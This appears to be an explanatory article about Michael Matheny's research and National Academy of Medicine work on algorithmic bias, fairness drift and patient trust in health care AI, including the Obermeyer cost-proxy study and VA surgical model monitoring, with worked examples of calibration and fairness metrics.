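# Michael Matheny on equity, bias and trust in health care AI

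## Who Michael Matheny is and how a medical algorithm becomes unfair

Michael E. Matheny is a general internist and a researcher in biomedical informatics, the study of how health care collects and uses data. He directs the Center for Improving the Public's Health through Informatics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, where he is a professor of biomedical informatics, biostatistics and medicine. He also works part-time as a primary care physician at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for former members of the US armed forces. Since 2018 he has helped lead work on AI at the National Academy of Medicine, a private nonprofit that advises the country on health. Much of that work, and some of his own research, is about whether programs trained on records of past medical care serve all groups of patients equally well, and whether patients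 and clinicians have good reason to trust them.

According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Leadership* page, Matheny earned degrees in chemical engineering and medicine at the University of Kentucky, then master's degrees in public health at Harvard and biomedical informatics at MIT. In the VA profile *Tennessee Valley Researcher Inducted into the Esteemed National Academy of Medicine*, Woodruff credits him with more than 240 peer-reviewed articles. In much of his research, he looks for harm from drugs and medical devices already on the market. He has applied the same approach to software. In 2020 he and Vanderbilt colleagues built a system that warns hospital staff when a prediction model's performance deteriorates, and a speaker biography, *Michael Matheny, MD, MS, MPH*, lists "algorithm vigilance" among his research subjects. The National Academy of Medicine elected him a member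 in October 2025.

### His part in the main texts

Almost everything Matheny has published on equity is joint work, so how strongly a passage reflects his own view depends on his role in the text. The strongest evidence is the Academy's first large volume on the subject, published in 2019 and reissued by the National Academies Press in 2022 (the 2019 report). *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Matheny, Thadaney Israni and colleagues, 2022) lists him as the first of four editors and co-chair of a group of 27 authors. He is also the first author of the closing chapter, and the editors and the Academy took responsibility for the final content.

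His part in the Academy's AI Code of Conduct (the Code), a voluntary framework from 2025, was narrower. *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (Adams, Fontaine and colleagues, 2025) lists him as one of four editors. The Academy shares responsibility for the content with a separate group of 21 authors, including some from Microsoft, Google and Philips as well as universities and hospitals. Matheny is not one of them, so the Code is weaker evidence of his opinions than a chapter he wrote.

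The remaining three works are journal articles. Matheny was third of seven authors on a 2021 framework for building health equity into AI development, and first of twelve on a 2025 commentary in the journal *Health Affairs* that advised the incoming US administration. He was last author on a 2025 study of fairness drift, meaning changes over time in how evenly a model performs across groups. In biomedical research, the last position usually goes to the senior member of the team.

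Both Academy volumes are "special publications", and each carries a notice that the views belong to individual contributors and "do not represent formal consensus positions" of the Academy or of the authors' employers. Outside reviewers commented on drafts, but nobody asked them to endorse the contents and they did not see the final versions.

### What the terms mean

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that estimates a patient's risk of an outcome, such as death within 30 days of surgery. These models predate the current interest in AI. *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation* (Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues, 2023) describes decades of scores for falls, kidney disease and death in intensive care, which developers kept simple so that clinicians could use them at the bedside. Electronic health records and greater computing power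 later made models with far more inputs possible.

Calibration describes how closely predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 surgical patients a 10% risk of death, and 100 of them die. The model is perfectly calibrated for the thousand as a whole. Now suppose 900 of the patients belong to one group, in which 81 die, and 100 belong to another, in which 19 die. The real death rates are 9% and 19%, so the model understates the smaller group's risk by almost half. This error isn't visible in the overall figure because the larger group dominates the average.

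Hospitals often give extra attention to patients whose score is above a certain threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model leaves unflagged. If 50 of 1,000 patients will die and the model flags 40 of them, its sensitivity is 80%. If it leaves 855 of the other 950 unflagged, its specificity is 90%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, and the same threshold can produce quite different sensitivity and specificity in two groups.

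In this literature, algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how well or how fairly a model serves different groups of patients. Health equity is the wider aim of reducing, and eventually eliminating, avoidable and unfair differences in health between social groups. A model can show no bias on a chosen measure and still fail to improve equity, or even worsen it, as the case at the end of this section shows.

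### Three routes to unfairness

**Groups missing from the training data.** Data are representative when their mix of patients matches the population in which a tool will be used. On February 7, 2024, Matheny gave a talk titled *Opportunities and Challenges in the use of AI and ML in Healthcare* in *Navigating the Future*, a webinar of the National Institute for Health Care Management Foundation. His example on the slide headed "Algorithmic Bias" was the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. A University of Michigan study had compared oximeter readings with oxygen measured directly in arterial blood. Among patients whose oximeter showed 92–96%, the arterial level was below 88% in 12% of Black patients and 4% of white patients. Staff who trusted the reading would have missed low oxygen three times as often in the Black patients.

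Matheny attributed this largely to training data that came mostly from white people. Nazer and colleagues class the same fault as measurement bias, and point out that a prediction model with oximeter readings as a main input can disadvantage Black patients even if its own training data include plenty of them. The two accounts are compatible. A manufacturer that tunes a sensor on mostly white volunteers creates an error that carries over into models that use the sensor's readings, and recruiting more Black patients for one of those models doesn't fix the sensor.

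A large dataset can also be unrepresentative. Nazer and colleagues cite a model for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, whose developers used VA records on more than 700,000 patients. The patients' average age was 62, and over 90% were men. Nazer and colleagues warn that the model may be less reliable for younger women, but they report no measurements of this.

**Use in a setting the tool was not built for.** Those kidney data may be representative enough for a VA hospital whose patients are mostly older men, but not for a hospital that adopts the model and has younger patients, half of them women. The data can also become outdated at a hospital already using the model. Nazer and colleagues distinguish covariate drift, in which the mix of patients changes, from concept drift, in which the link between the inputs and the outcome changes.

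Matheny spent more of his talk on this problem than on race. His group had tested several kinds of model, from regression formulas to neural networks, against changes in outcome rates, in patient mix and in the links between patient characteristics and outcomes. He told the audience of NIHCM's *Navigating the Future* that all of them performed worse over time, with neural networks apparently the least affected. He added that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had the same weakness. In one comparison, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks had varied widely across three months of updates.

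He also described a remedy that his team had tried. In a randomized trial at 20 VA cardiac catheterization laboratories, where doctors thread a tube into the heart's vessels, some sites received coaching in quality improvement, some a dashboard with machine-learning risk estimates, and some both. Matheny reported an odds ratio of 0.54 for acute kidney injury after 18 months, a substantial reduction. The trial ran through the pandemic, and a second set of algorithms monitored the risk models and updated them as their performance slipped. Matheny believed the team could not have finished without these algorithms. This is good evidence that monitoring can keep a model accurate overall. It doesn't show whether the model stayed fair, because he gave one result for all patients together, and drift is an equity problem only when it harms some groups more than others.

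**A prediction target that reflects past inequity.** Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who spoke later in the same webinar, said unrepresentative data was a major problem but fairly easy to understand and fix, and he thought choosing what to predict was harder. Nazer and colleagues give an example of this second problem, which they call label bias. Suppose a health system wants to direct cancer screening to places with high cancer rates, and trains a model on recorded cases. Communities that already get a lot of screening have more recorded cases, so the model directs more screening to them, while cancers in poorly served communities go unrecorded.

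### The Obermeyer study

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known demonstration of this last route in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which Matheny's texts cite. They examined a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", programs that offer dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. Researchers usually cannot see inside these products, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the quantity the tool predicted and the patients' later health.

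The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk went automatically onto the list for the program. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them. The tool did not use race as an input.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration by race. Write R for the risk score and Y for whatever the score is supposed to track. The tool is unbiased in this sense if, at every score, the average of Y is the same in both groups:

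E[Y | R, white] = E[Y | R, Black]

The result then depends on what Y stands for. The tool passed when Y was the next year's medical costs, which at the median score were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. It failed when Y was health, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia.

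The tool was biased because its developers had it predict cost as a stand-in for need. Cost seemed a sensible choice because sicker people generally receive more care and the programs were partly meant to save money. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. As the researchers wrote, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health." More data, or more representative data, would only have made the cost predictions more accurate. Leaving race out did not help either, because the gap was already present in the spending records.

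The study's most quoted figures are easy to misread. The abstract of *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* gives 17.7% and 46.5% as the "percentage of Black patients receiving additional help" before and after a remedy. The full paper makes clear that this is the Black share of the patients automatically selected for the program, not a share of all Black patients. The increase comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. No hospital carried this out, and the procedure relied on data about patients' later health, which would not be available to a forecasting tool.

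A second exercise in the same paper gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the variable each model predicted. None of the models used race as an input.

| Target of the new model | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

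Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-ranked patients. The new model was modestly less accurate at identifying patients with high spending. Its highest-ranked patients accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. Chronic conditions are a better target but still an imperfect one, because a condition is counted only after a doctor has diagnosed it. People who see doctors less often may therefore look healthier than they are.

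Doctors had a say in enrollment but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%.

Patients' trust in health care may affect the spending data the algorithm uses. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons for the lower spending on Black patients, including discrimination, barriers such as transport and work, and the reduced trust in health care that Black patients report after a long history of mistreatment. They did not measure how much each contributed. If distrust keeps people away from care, a cost-based tool will record their absence as good health and offer them less help. Sagona, Dai and colleagues (2025),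 in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*, add that such errors may be especially harmful because a computed score looks objective. They also expect communities with low trust in medicine to be even more suspicious of AI.

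## The 2019 report: representative data, equity as a goal and trust through transparency

Matheny wrote the opening and closing chapters of the 2019 report with Sonoo Thadaney Israni of Stanford University, who co-chaired the working group with him, and Danielle Whicher and Mahnoor Ahmed of the National Academy of Medicine. Other experts wrote most of the material in between. The first and last chapters are therefore the best guide to his views in 2019, although readers can't tell which of the four wrote a given sentence.

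### From poor data to inequity and distrust

Matheny and colleagues write in the closing chapter that an AI tool can't be better than the data its developers build it on and use to keep it up to date. They think the United States has some data representative of its population, such as national insurance claims, and thorough records in a few places, such as Indiana, where health care providers exchange them. But developers often train tools on data that don't match the population.

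Matheny and colleagues give some reasons in the opening chapter. Most of the DNA that scientists have sequenced comes from people of European descent. Separate organizations hold most health records and gain little by sharing them, and the main obstacle is financial rather than legal, according to a legal review cited in the chapter. Records also rarely cover living conditions, such as air quality or access to healthy food.

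A tool trained on such data reproduces, on a large scale, the gaps in the data and any prejudice in the care that produced them. The four authors draw on Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* for the point that a biased tool used nationwide can harm far more people than a biased doctor, who harms only his or her own patients. They expect distrust to follow if some patients do worse because of AI. In the report's summary, Matheny and colleagues state that biased tools have already damaged public trust, but neither the summary nor the closing chapter cites a survey of patients to support this.

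The opening chapter also describes how AI could cause inequity without being biased. AI is expensive to install and maintain, so small and rural health systems will probably adopt it late. If the tools work, patients of richer hospitals will benefit first. The summary therefore calls for national help for places with few resources.

Insurance claims are a questionable example of good data. They may cover the whole population, but they record what insurers paid for, and using spending as the target biased the tool in the Obermeyer study. The four authors warn about human bias in recorded outcomes, but the closing chapter offers no specific remedy for a badly chosen target.

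In February 2020 Matheny, Whicher and Thadaney Israni, without Ahmed, condensed the report into a two-page Viewpoint in *JAMA*. They urged health systems to put equity, inclusion and human rights first. The American Medical Association quotes the list of seven challenges that ends the article. Four are about equity or trust: biased and unrepresentative data, too little priority for equity and inclusion, the risk of wider disparities, and low trust. The others are unrealistic expectations, uncertain regulation and liability, and too little evaluation before wide use. In a Vanderbilt press release that Medical Xpress (2019) carried, Matheny said he hoped the report would add to the discussion of inclusivity and fairness.

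### The proposed remedies

The report's most concrete proposal is for developers to publish a standard description of the data behind each tool. It would cover the data's sources, the changes developers made, known quality problems, the rules for including or excluding patients, and summary statistics on the patients included. A hospital could then compare those patients with its own. Individual records would stay private, but an independent examiner could check the data. Matheny and colleagues admit that some methods for judging data quality did not yet exist.

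They also want developers to report the gender, race, age and other characteristics of their teams. Their example, from the opening chapter, is Apple's HealthKit, which let users record copper and selenium intake before it offered a menstrual cycle tracker. The development team reportedly included no women. The story is plausible evidence that a uniform team can overlook an obvious need, but it doesn't show that publishing a team's makeup would make its products fairer.

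Better data would require more sharing, and Matheny and colleagues want a public discussion of who may reuse patients' records, for what purposes and with what safeguards. US organizations may reuse fully de-identified records without asking the patients, but Matheny and colleagues point out that people disagree about what counts as de-identified, and cite a 2019 lawsuit over a partnership between Google and the University of Chicago. They compare the possible outcome to the case of Henrietta Lacks, whose cells researchers cultured in 1951 without her consent, and whose family received nothing when others made money from the cells. In the closing chapter they add that the patients who know least about AI may also be the least aware that anyone profits from their data. If distrustful groups refuse to share their records, the pooled data will represent them even less well.

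The last remedy in the report is outside review of health AI products by a neutral agency, or by a committee within an existing public or private body, that would also protect developers' intellectual property. The report described self-governance by technology companies as a failure and cited Google, which dissolved its AI ethics board in April 2019. It based the proposal on a scheme for research on Facebook data, in which one group of independent academics had full access to the data and ran the analyses, and a second group, without that access, published the results. Funders with different political leanings paid for the work, and Facebook could not veto the findings.

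That scheme shows how outsiders can examine a company's data without releasing them. It is a weaker model for product review, because the academics were studying elections and had no power to keep products off the market. The proposal does not specify whether review would be compulsory, what standard a product would have to meet, or what would happen if it failed.

### Equity as a fifth aim

Many US health care leaders already judged reforms by four aims: better health, better care experience, clinician well-being and lower cost. Matheny and colleagues proposed adding health equity to make a Quintuple Aim. They reasoned that organizations improve what they measure and should therefore state equity as a goal and track it. At the end of the chapter, they recommended that health systems start with a real problem, compare AI with other solutions, and expand the ones that meet all five aims.

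In the summary, Matheny and colleagues introduce the idea as "what might be termed a new Quintuple Aim", though others may have proposed a fifth aim before. In January 2022, Shantanu Nundy, Lisa Cooper and Kedar Mate also argued in *JAMA* for equity as the fifth aim, applying it to health care improvement in general.

The proposal includes no measure of equity and no rule for what to do when the aims conflict. A program that cuts costs by directing help to the patients with the highest past spending, for example, might do badly on equity. Two hospitals could therefore make opposite decisions about the same tool and both claim to follow the Quintuple Aim.

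### How much transparency a tool needs

The closing chapter's account of trust depends on separating three kinds of openness that people often confuse. Data transparency covers where the training data came from, what they mean and how good they are. Algorithmic transparency covers how the program turns inputs into a result. Performance transparency, which the chapter also calls product or output transparency, covers how well the tool works. The authors want full openness about data and performance in every case. For algorithms, the requirement varies with four things:

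- how accurate the tool is known to be
- how clear its recommended action is to the user
- how much risk it poses to the patient
- how likely it is to create legal liability

Matheny and colleagues see less need to disclose the whole algorithm if a tool is accurate, clear, low in risk and unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, but they start from a high requirement for disclosure if it directly affects a patient's health or quality of life. The table applies the scheme to two invented tools. One predicts which patients will miss an appointment, so a clinic can send them an extra reminder. The other predicts death within 30 days of surgery, to help a hospital decide whether to operate.

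| | Appointment reminders | Death after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Known accuracy | High | High on average |
| Recommended action | Clear: send a message | Unclear: the surgeon sees a percentage |
| Risk to the patient | An unnecessary message | An unsafe operation, or refusal of a needed one |
| Legal liability | Unlikely | Likely after a bad outcome |
| Openness about data and performance | Full | Full |
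| Openness about the algorithm | Partial may be enough | High |

The requirement depends on how people use the tool as well as on the software. Suppose the clinic stops sending reminders and instead double-books the slots of patients who seem likely to miss them. Those who do arrive may wait longer or get less time with the doctor. The program is the same, but the risk to patients is higher, so the case for disclosing how it works is stronger.

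The scheme has no formula or thresholds. The authors leave the details to developers, health systems, users and regulators, so the scheme doesn't settle whether very high accuracy can make up for high risk. An overall accuracy figure can also hide errors in a smaller group, which is a problem for equity. Reporting performance in full would reveal these errors only if it included results for each group, and the closing chapter contains no explicit request for separate results.

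Sagona and colleagues offer some support for being less strict about algorithms. They say most methods for explaining an opaque model use a second, simpler model to imitate its predictions. The explanation is therefore only an approximation, and they doubt it will increase trust. They compare AI to acetaminophen, a painkiller that people trust after decades of safe use although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. But the lack of exact explanations makes the high-risk case harder. If the surgical model is a large neural network, its developer can publish every detail and the surgeon may still not know why one patient's score is high.

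### Whose trust the report means

The scheme is mainly about the trust of clinicians, hospitals and regulators, since few patients will read a developer's rules for selecting records. Matheny and colleagues present transparency as a way to overcome obstacles to the "acceptance and widespread use of AI". They expect adopters to check the data for bias and want health system leaders to understand the return on investment.

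Elsewhere, the report describes patients as the source of the data, who should have a say in its reuse and may lose trust in health care if AI treats them badly. It also calls for clinicians to learn how to discuss AI with patients. But it doesn't explain how technical documents written for hospitals would increase patients' trust.

Even among staff, transparency may not be the top concern. In *Bridging trust gaps*, Sides, Kbaier and colleagues (2025) asked 133 primary care workers in Britain's National Health Service to rank four qualities of trustworthy AI. Ethics came first, then fairness, accountability and transparency. The data are from 2023 and the sample included administrators and managers, so the ranking is weak evidence of what would persuade a US doctor.

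### Evidence on patients' trust

In a survey of 2,039 US adults in June and July 2023, 65.8% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them (Nong and Platt, 2025, *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*).

General trust in the health system was the strongest predictor of trusting it to use AI responsibly. People with high general trust had about four times the odds of trusting it to do so, while those who had experienced discrimination in care had odds about a third lower. Knowledge of AI, which the researchers tested with a single true-or-false question, had no clear association with trust. The survey can't show causation, but it gives little reason to think that teaching patients facts about AI would be enough to build trust.

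Sagona and colleagues expect communities with low trust in medicine to be especially wary of AI. After adjusting for general trust, discrimination and other factors, Nong and Platt found that Black respondents were no less likely than white respondents to trust their health system to use AI responsibly, and somewhat more likely to trust it to protect them from harm. Trust may have differed before the adjustment, but these results fit the view that wariness of AI stems from people's wider experience of health care.

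Many patients don't know that AI is part of medicine. In *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, a 2026 survey in a public health system that serves many low-income patients, 43% of respondents had heard of AI for diagnosis and 40% had heard of AI for predicting illness or death. Only 5% of the people invited took part, so these figures are rough.

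Many of the patients, clinicians and developers interviewed for *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of heart care, considered transparency essential to patient trust, although some patients cared only about getting the right result. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, also from 2025, likewise expected that telling patients about AI would build trust.

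In experiments, however, people tended to trust a doctor less when they learned only that the doctor used AI. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, randomly assigned 1,762 US adults to read one of four descriptions of the same doctor, then asked how likely they were to seek the doctor's help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.63 when the description ruled out AI, 0.50 when it didn't mention AI, 0.34 for moderate use and about 0.30 for extensive use. Trust in the doctor also fell, and the aversion to AI use was similar across age, gender, education and political party.

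Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, found a smaller effect among 1,276 US adults who saw advertisements for fictional family doctors. On a five-point scale, trustworthiness averaged 3.88 when the advertisement didn't mention AI and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it did. Even mentioning AI for administrative work lowered the rating. The wording may explain part of the difference from Chen and Cui's results. Chen and Cui gave ChatGPT as their example of AI, and people may trust a general chatbot less than a tested medical device.

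Neither experiment justifies hiding AI use from patients, because the participants never discovered that a doctor had used AI without telling them. That discovery might do more damage than early disclosure. Health systems lack agreed rules on what to tell patients, and *AI and Patient Trust in Health Care* (Jackson, August 2026) still called for specific guidelines on informed consent.

Details about an AI tool affect trust differently from the mere fact that it is used. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine they had a rash and choose between pairs of clinic visits. Every visit involved AI, but the researchers randomly varied its performance, training data and oversight. Participants' trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern as their choices.

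| Feature of the visit | Increase in the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | 32.5 percentage points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | 24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| Representative training data | 11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | 11.1 |
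| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

The comparison for the first three rows is an AI that performs worse than a general practitioner. For training data, it is no information.

These results support much of the 2019 report. People valued good performance most, but they also valued representative data. The Mayo Clinic stood in for national laboratories that would test health AI, an idea close to Matheny's neutral reviewer. People gave its certificate as much weight as FDA approval. But Bracic and colleagues found that people reacted no worse to an AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients than to one that came with no information about its training data. Developers with representative data therefore have a reason to advertise it, but patients' choices alone would put little pressure on other developers to improve their data.

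Another experiment suggests that patients pay little attention to external validation, one of the most useful facts about a tool because it bears on whether the tool works outside the setting where it was developed. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients different labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Adding regulatory approval raised the probability that patients would trust the app by 19.3 percentage points, and high rather than low accuracy raised it by 16.6 points. Describing external rather than internal validation raised it by only 2.8 points.

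The labels also raised trust more among patients with high health literacy, who could easily read medical information, than among those with low literacy. Regulatory approval increased trust by 25.1 points in the high-literacy group and 13.6 points in the low-literacy group. For accuracy, the increases were 22.0 and 11.1 points. More than three quarters of Zhu and colleagues' sample held at least a bachelor's degree, so the general public may respond less strongly. Written disclosure may therefore be least helpful to patients who already find health information hard to use.

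## From design principles to measurement: the 2021 framework and the study of fairness drift

The 2019 report made equity a goal of health care AI but gave no way to measure it. Matheny's later work moved toward measurement. In 2021 he helped write a framework for developers. Between 2022 and 2025 he and Sharon Davis, a Vanderbilt colleague, described how a fair model could become unfair after release, then looked for this change in ten years of VA surgical records.

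### The 2021 framework

Dankwa-Mullan, Scheufele, Matheny and four colleagues published *A Proposed Framework on Integrating Health Equity and Racial Justice* during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI tools for managing the disease were spreading quickly, and the disease was doing the most damage in minority and poorer communities. The authors saw a risk that the new tools would add to existing inequities.

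The title names racial justice as well as health equity. Racial justice usually means fair treatment of people of all races that leads to equal opportunities and outcomes. Leaving race out of a model, as the developers of the tool in the Obermeyer study did, is not enough to achieve it.

The framework pairs ethical problems in AI with principles of health equity and applies them throughout a tool's development. For example, when choosing the problem, the Obermeyer tool's developers would ask whether future spending was the right thing to predict. When collecting data, they would ask whether people who struggle to see a doctor appear in the records. In testing, they would compare the health of Black and white patients with equal scores, and after release they would check who got help.

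These are sensible questions, but the 2021 paper is a commentary and does not test whether teams that follow the framework build fairer tools. Four of its seven authors worked at IBM Watson Health, then IBM's health data and AI business. They knew how companies develop such tools, but their employer had a commercial interest in the field. Matheny was the third author, so the paper is better evidence of what he was willing to endorse than of what he wrote himself.

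### From principles to fairness drift

In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) turned to what happens after a tool is released. They defined fairness drift as performance that changes more in one group than in another. They asked how to test for it, how to update a model so that it remains useful to all patients, and when a hospital should pause a tool that has become less fair.

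They also gave an example of how hard drift is to interpret. Vanderbilt used a model to predict suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, about one in 19 flagged patients had that outcome. In February 2021 the figure suddenly fell to one in 136 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. In the original group the figure was still about one in 22, so the model had not broken down.

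Other obstacles are practical. Licenses may prohibit hospitals from adjusting commercial models, and small hospitals may have too few patients to distinguish drift from chance variation. A successful tool can also distort the data needed to update it. When its warnings lead doctors to prevent deaths, those high-risk patients are recorded as survivors, and a model updated on these records may underestimate the risk to similar patients.

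Two years later, Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, proposed a maintenance program as part of algorithmovigilance, the continuous monitoring of health algorithms for harm. In a presentation to federal advisers on health technology, Embi (2024) compared this to the monitoring of drugs for side effects. The program combines four approaches:

- **Preventive:** developers design models that are less sensitive to change.
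- **Preemptive:** staff watch for upcoming changes, such as new software or clinical guidelines, and adjust models in advance.
- **Responsive:** software tracks performance and triggers an update when it declines.
- **Reactive:** clinicians report problems, and the team investigates.

Davis and colleagues want hospitals to rely on complaints only as a last resort, because clinicians who have seen a model fail may not trust it again. They say a successful tool must be fair, but their descriptions of the four approaches include no separate checks by race or sex, so a hospital could adopt the whole program and still overlook fairness drift.

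### Ten years of surgical predictions

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, measured fairness drift using data from 1,739,666 operations at VA facilities from 2013 to 2023. Matheny was the last of the four authors. The team based its models on an American College of Surgeons calculator that patients and surgeons use to discuss the risks of an operation. Separate models predicted death within 30 days, unplanned readmission and pneumonia. All three were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

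The researchers trained the models on operations from 2013, without using race or ethnicity as inputs. They checked performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, with and without updating. For the updated version, software compared predicted risks with actual outcomes and raised an alert when calibration got worse. A second procedure then selected the mildest correction that was adequate. It could rescale the risk estimates but could not retrain the model. Both steps pooled data from all patients, as hospitals usually do.

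For any performance measure M, the fairness gap at time t is:

G(t) = M(t) in the disadvantaged group − M(t) in the advantaged group

Davis and colleagues calculated the gap, G, for race by subtracting the value for white patients from the value for Black patients, and for sex by subtracting the value for men from the value for women. A gap of zero means parity, and fairness drift is a change in G over time. A positive gap in accuracy means the model does better for the disadvantaged group, while a positive gap in a measure of error means it does worse.

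The clearest drift by race was in the pneumonia model. On 2013 data, it was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Accuracy then declined for both groups, but faster for Black patients, and the gap grew. The model had evidently become less accurate for Black patients than for white patients, which a single fairness test before release would have missed. Updating the model made it more accurate for both groups but did not close the gap.

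Only about 2% of operations led to pneumonia, so accuracy depended almost entirely on the patients who did not get it. Specificity followed the same pattern as accuracy, which means the growing accuracy gap came mostly from false alarms and is not evidence that the model missed more pneumonia in Black patients. In the readmission model, the racial gaps stayed stable although overall performance declined.

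When the researchers did not update the models, the accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three. Updating had a different effect on each model.

| Model | Initial accuracy gap (women minus men) | Number of updates | Effect of updating on the widened gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | +12.5 percentage points | 2 | Partly restored |
| Readmission | +9.6 | 6 | Nearly restored |
| Pneumonia | +9.0 | 4 | No effect |

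All three models started out more accurate for women, so the widening most likely means that accuracy fell further for men.

Updating restored the readmission model's overall accuracy but lowered its sensitivity to below the 2013 level. This is probably because readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so the old model would have overestimated risk and flagged too many patients. Scaling the estimates down would remove false alarms but also some correct warnings.

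Rescaling also has limited power to correct differences between groups. Its simpler forms keep patients in the same order of risk, so a model that is poor at telling which Black patients are at high risk of pneumonia will still be poor at this after the update.

### How one threshold produces opposite gaps

On the 2013 test data, the readmission model's sensitivity was 0.138 lower for women than for men, and its specificity was 0.114 higher. It missed a larger share of the women who returned to the hospital but wrongly flagged a smaller share of those who did not.

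One shared threshold can produce both gaps. Davis and colleagues flagged every patient with a predicted readmission risk above 8.8%. Women had a lower readmission rate than men, so a model that reflects this will give them lower scores on average. A smaller share of women then crosses the threshold, even among those who are later readmitted. The invented numbers below produce gaps close to the real ones.

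| | 1,000 men | 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who return to the hospital | 100 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged | 70 | 28 |
| Of these, missed | 30 | 22 |
| False alarms | 297 | 205 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 56% |
| Specificity | 67% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 67% | 77% |

The model in this example is 10 points more accurate for women than for men, even though it misses 44% of the women who return and 30% of the men who return. Accuracy is higher for women because most women never return, and the model correctly leaves most of that group unflagged.

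These gaps can appear even if the risk estimates are equally good for both sexes. Davis and colleagues found no clear difference in calibration between women and men at the start, although the small number of women made the comparison imprecise. A lower threshold for women would raise the model's sensitivity for them, but a woman with a 7% risk might then get extra follow-up care while a man with an 8% risk did not.

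Of these competing standards, equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in each group, and equalized odds also requires the same specificity. According to the review *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, choosing between such measures is a policy decision. It should depend on what happens to flagged patients. If they get a helpful phone call, the missed women are the main concern. If surgeons refuse to operate on them, false alarms matter more, and men get more of those in this example.

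Improving one measure of fairness can make another worse. In an August 2026 study, *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An adjusted a model of hospital readmission among people with diabetes, partly by giving underrepresented groups more weight. The difference between racial groups in the share of patients flagged fell from 0.206 to 0.124, but the equalized odds ratio, which is 1 at parity, worsened from 0.444 to 0.291. When they tried the method on a separate set of Medicare claims, even the first measure got slightly worse.

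### When a smaller gap is not an improvement

A different problem with fairness gaps is that they can narrow because a model gets worse for one group, as happened with the VA pneumonia model. Davis and colleagues measured calibration error as the average distance between predicted and observed risk. Without updating, the error stayed about the same for women but grew for men, so the gap narrowed. Suppose the average error is 1.0 percentage point for women and rises from 0.6 to 0.9 for men. The gap falls from 0.4 to 0.1, even though women are no better off and men are worse off.

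Updating reduced the error for men more than for women, so the calibration gap grew again. A hospital that looked only at this gap might conclude that the update had done harm. Without updating, the accuracy gap in the same model had widened, so the old model was becoming less fair by accuracy but fairer by calibration. Hospitals therefore need to see the results for each group as well as the difference between them.

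### Parity of performance and racial justice

Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual (P < .01). A statistically significant trend can also be too small to matter to patients, as Davis and colleagues had warned in 2022.

Even this large dataset included few patients from some groups. The researchers compared only Black and white patients because the other racial groups were too small in each quarter. Women accounted for 9% of the operations. The 2013 test data included about 2,600 operations on women, probably with fewer than 30 deaths. The estimated gap between women and men in the model's sensitivity for death was +0.086, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.225 to 0.215. The model could have been much worse or much better at identifying women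 who would die than men who would.

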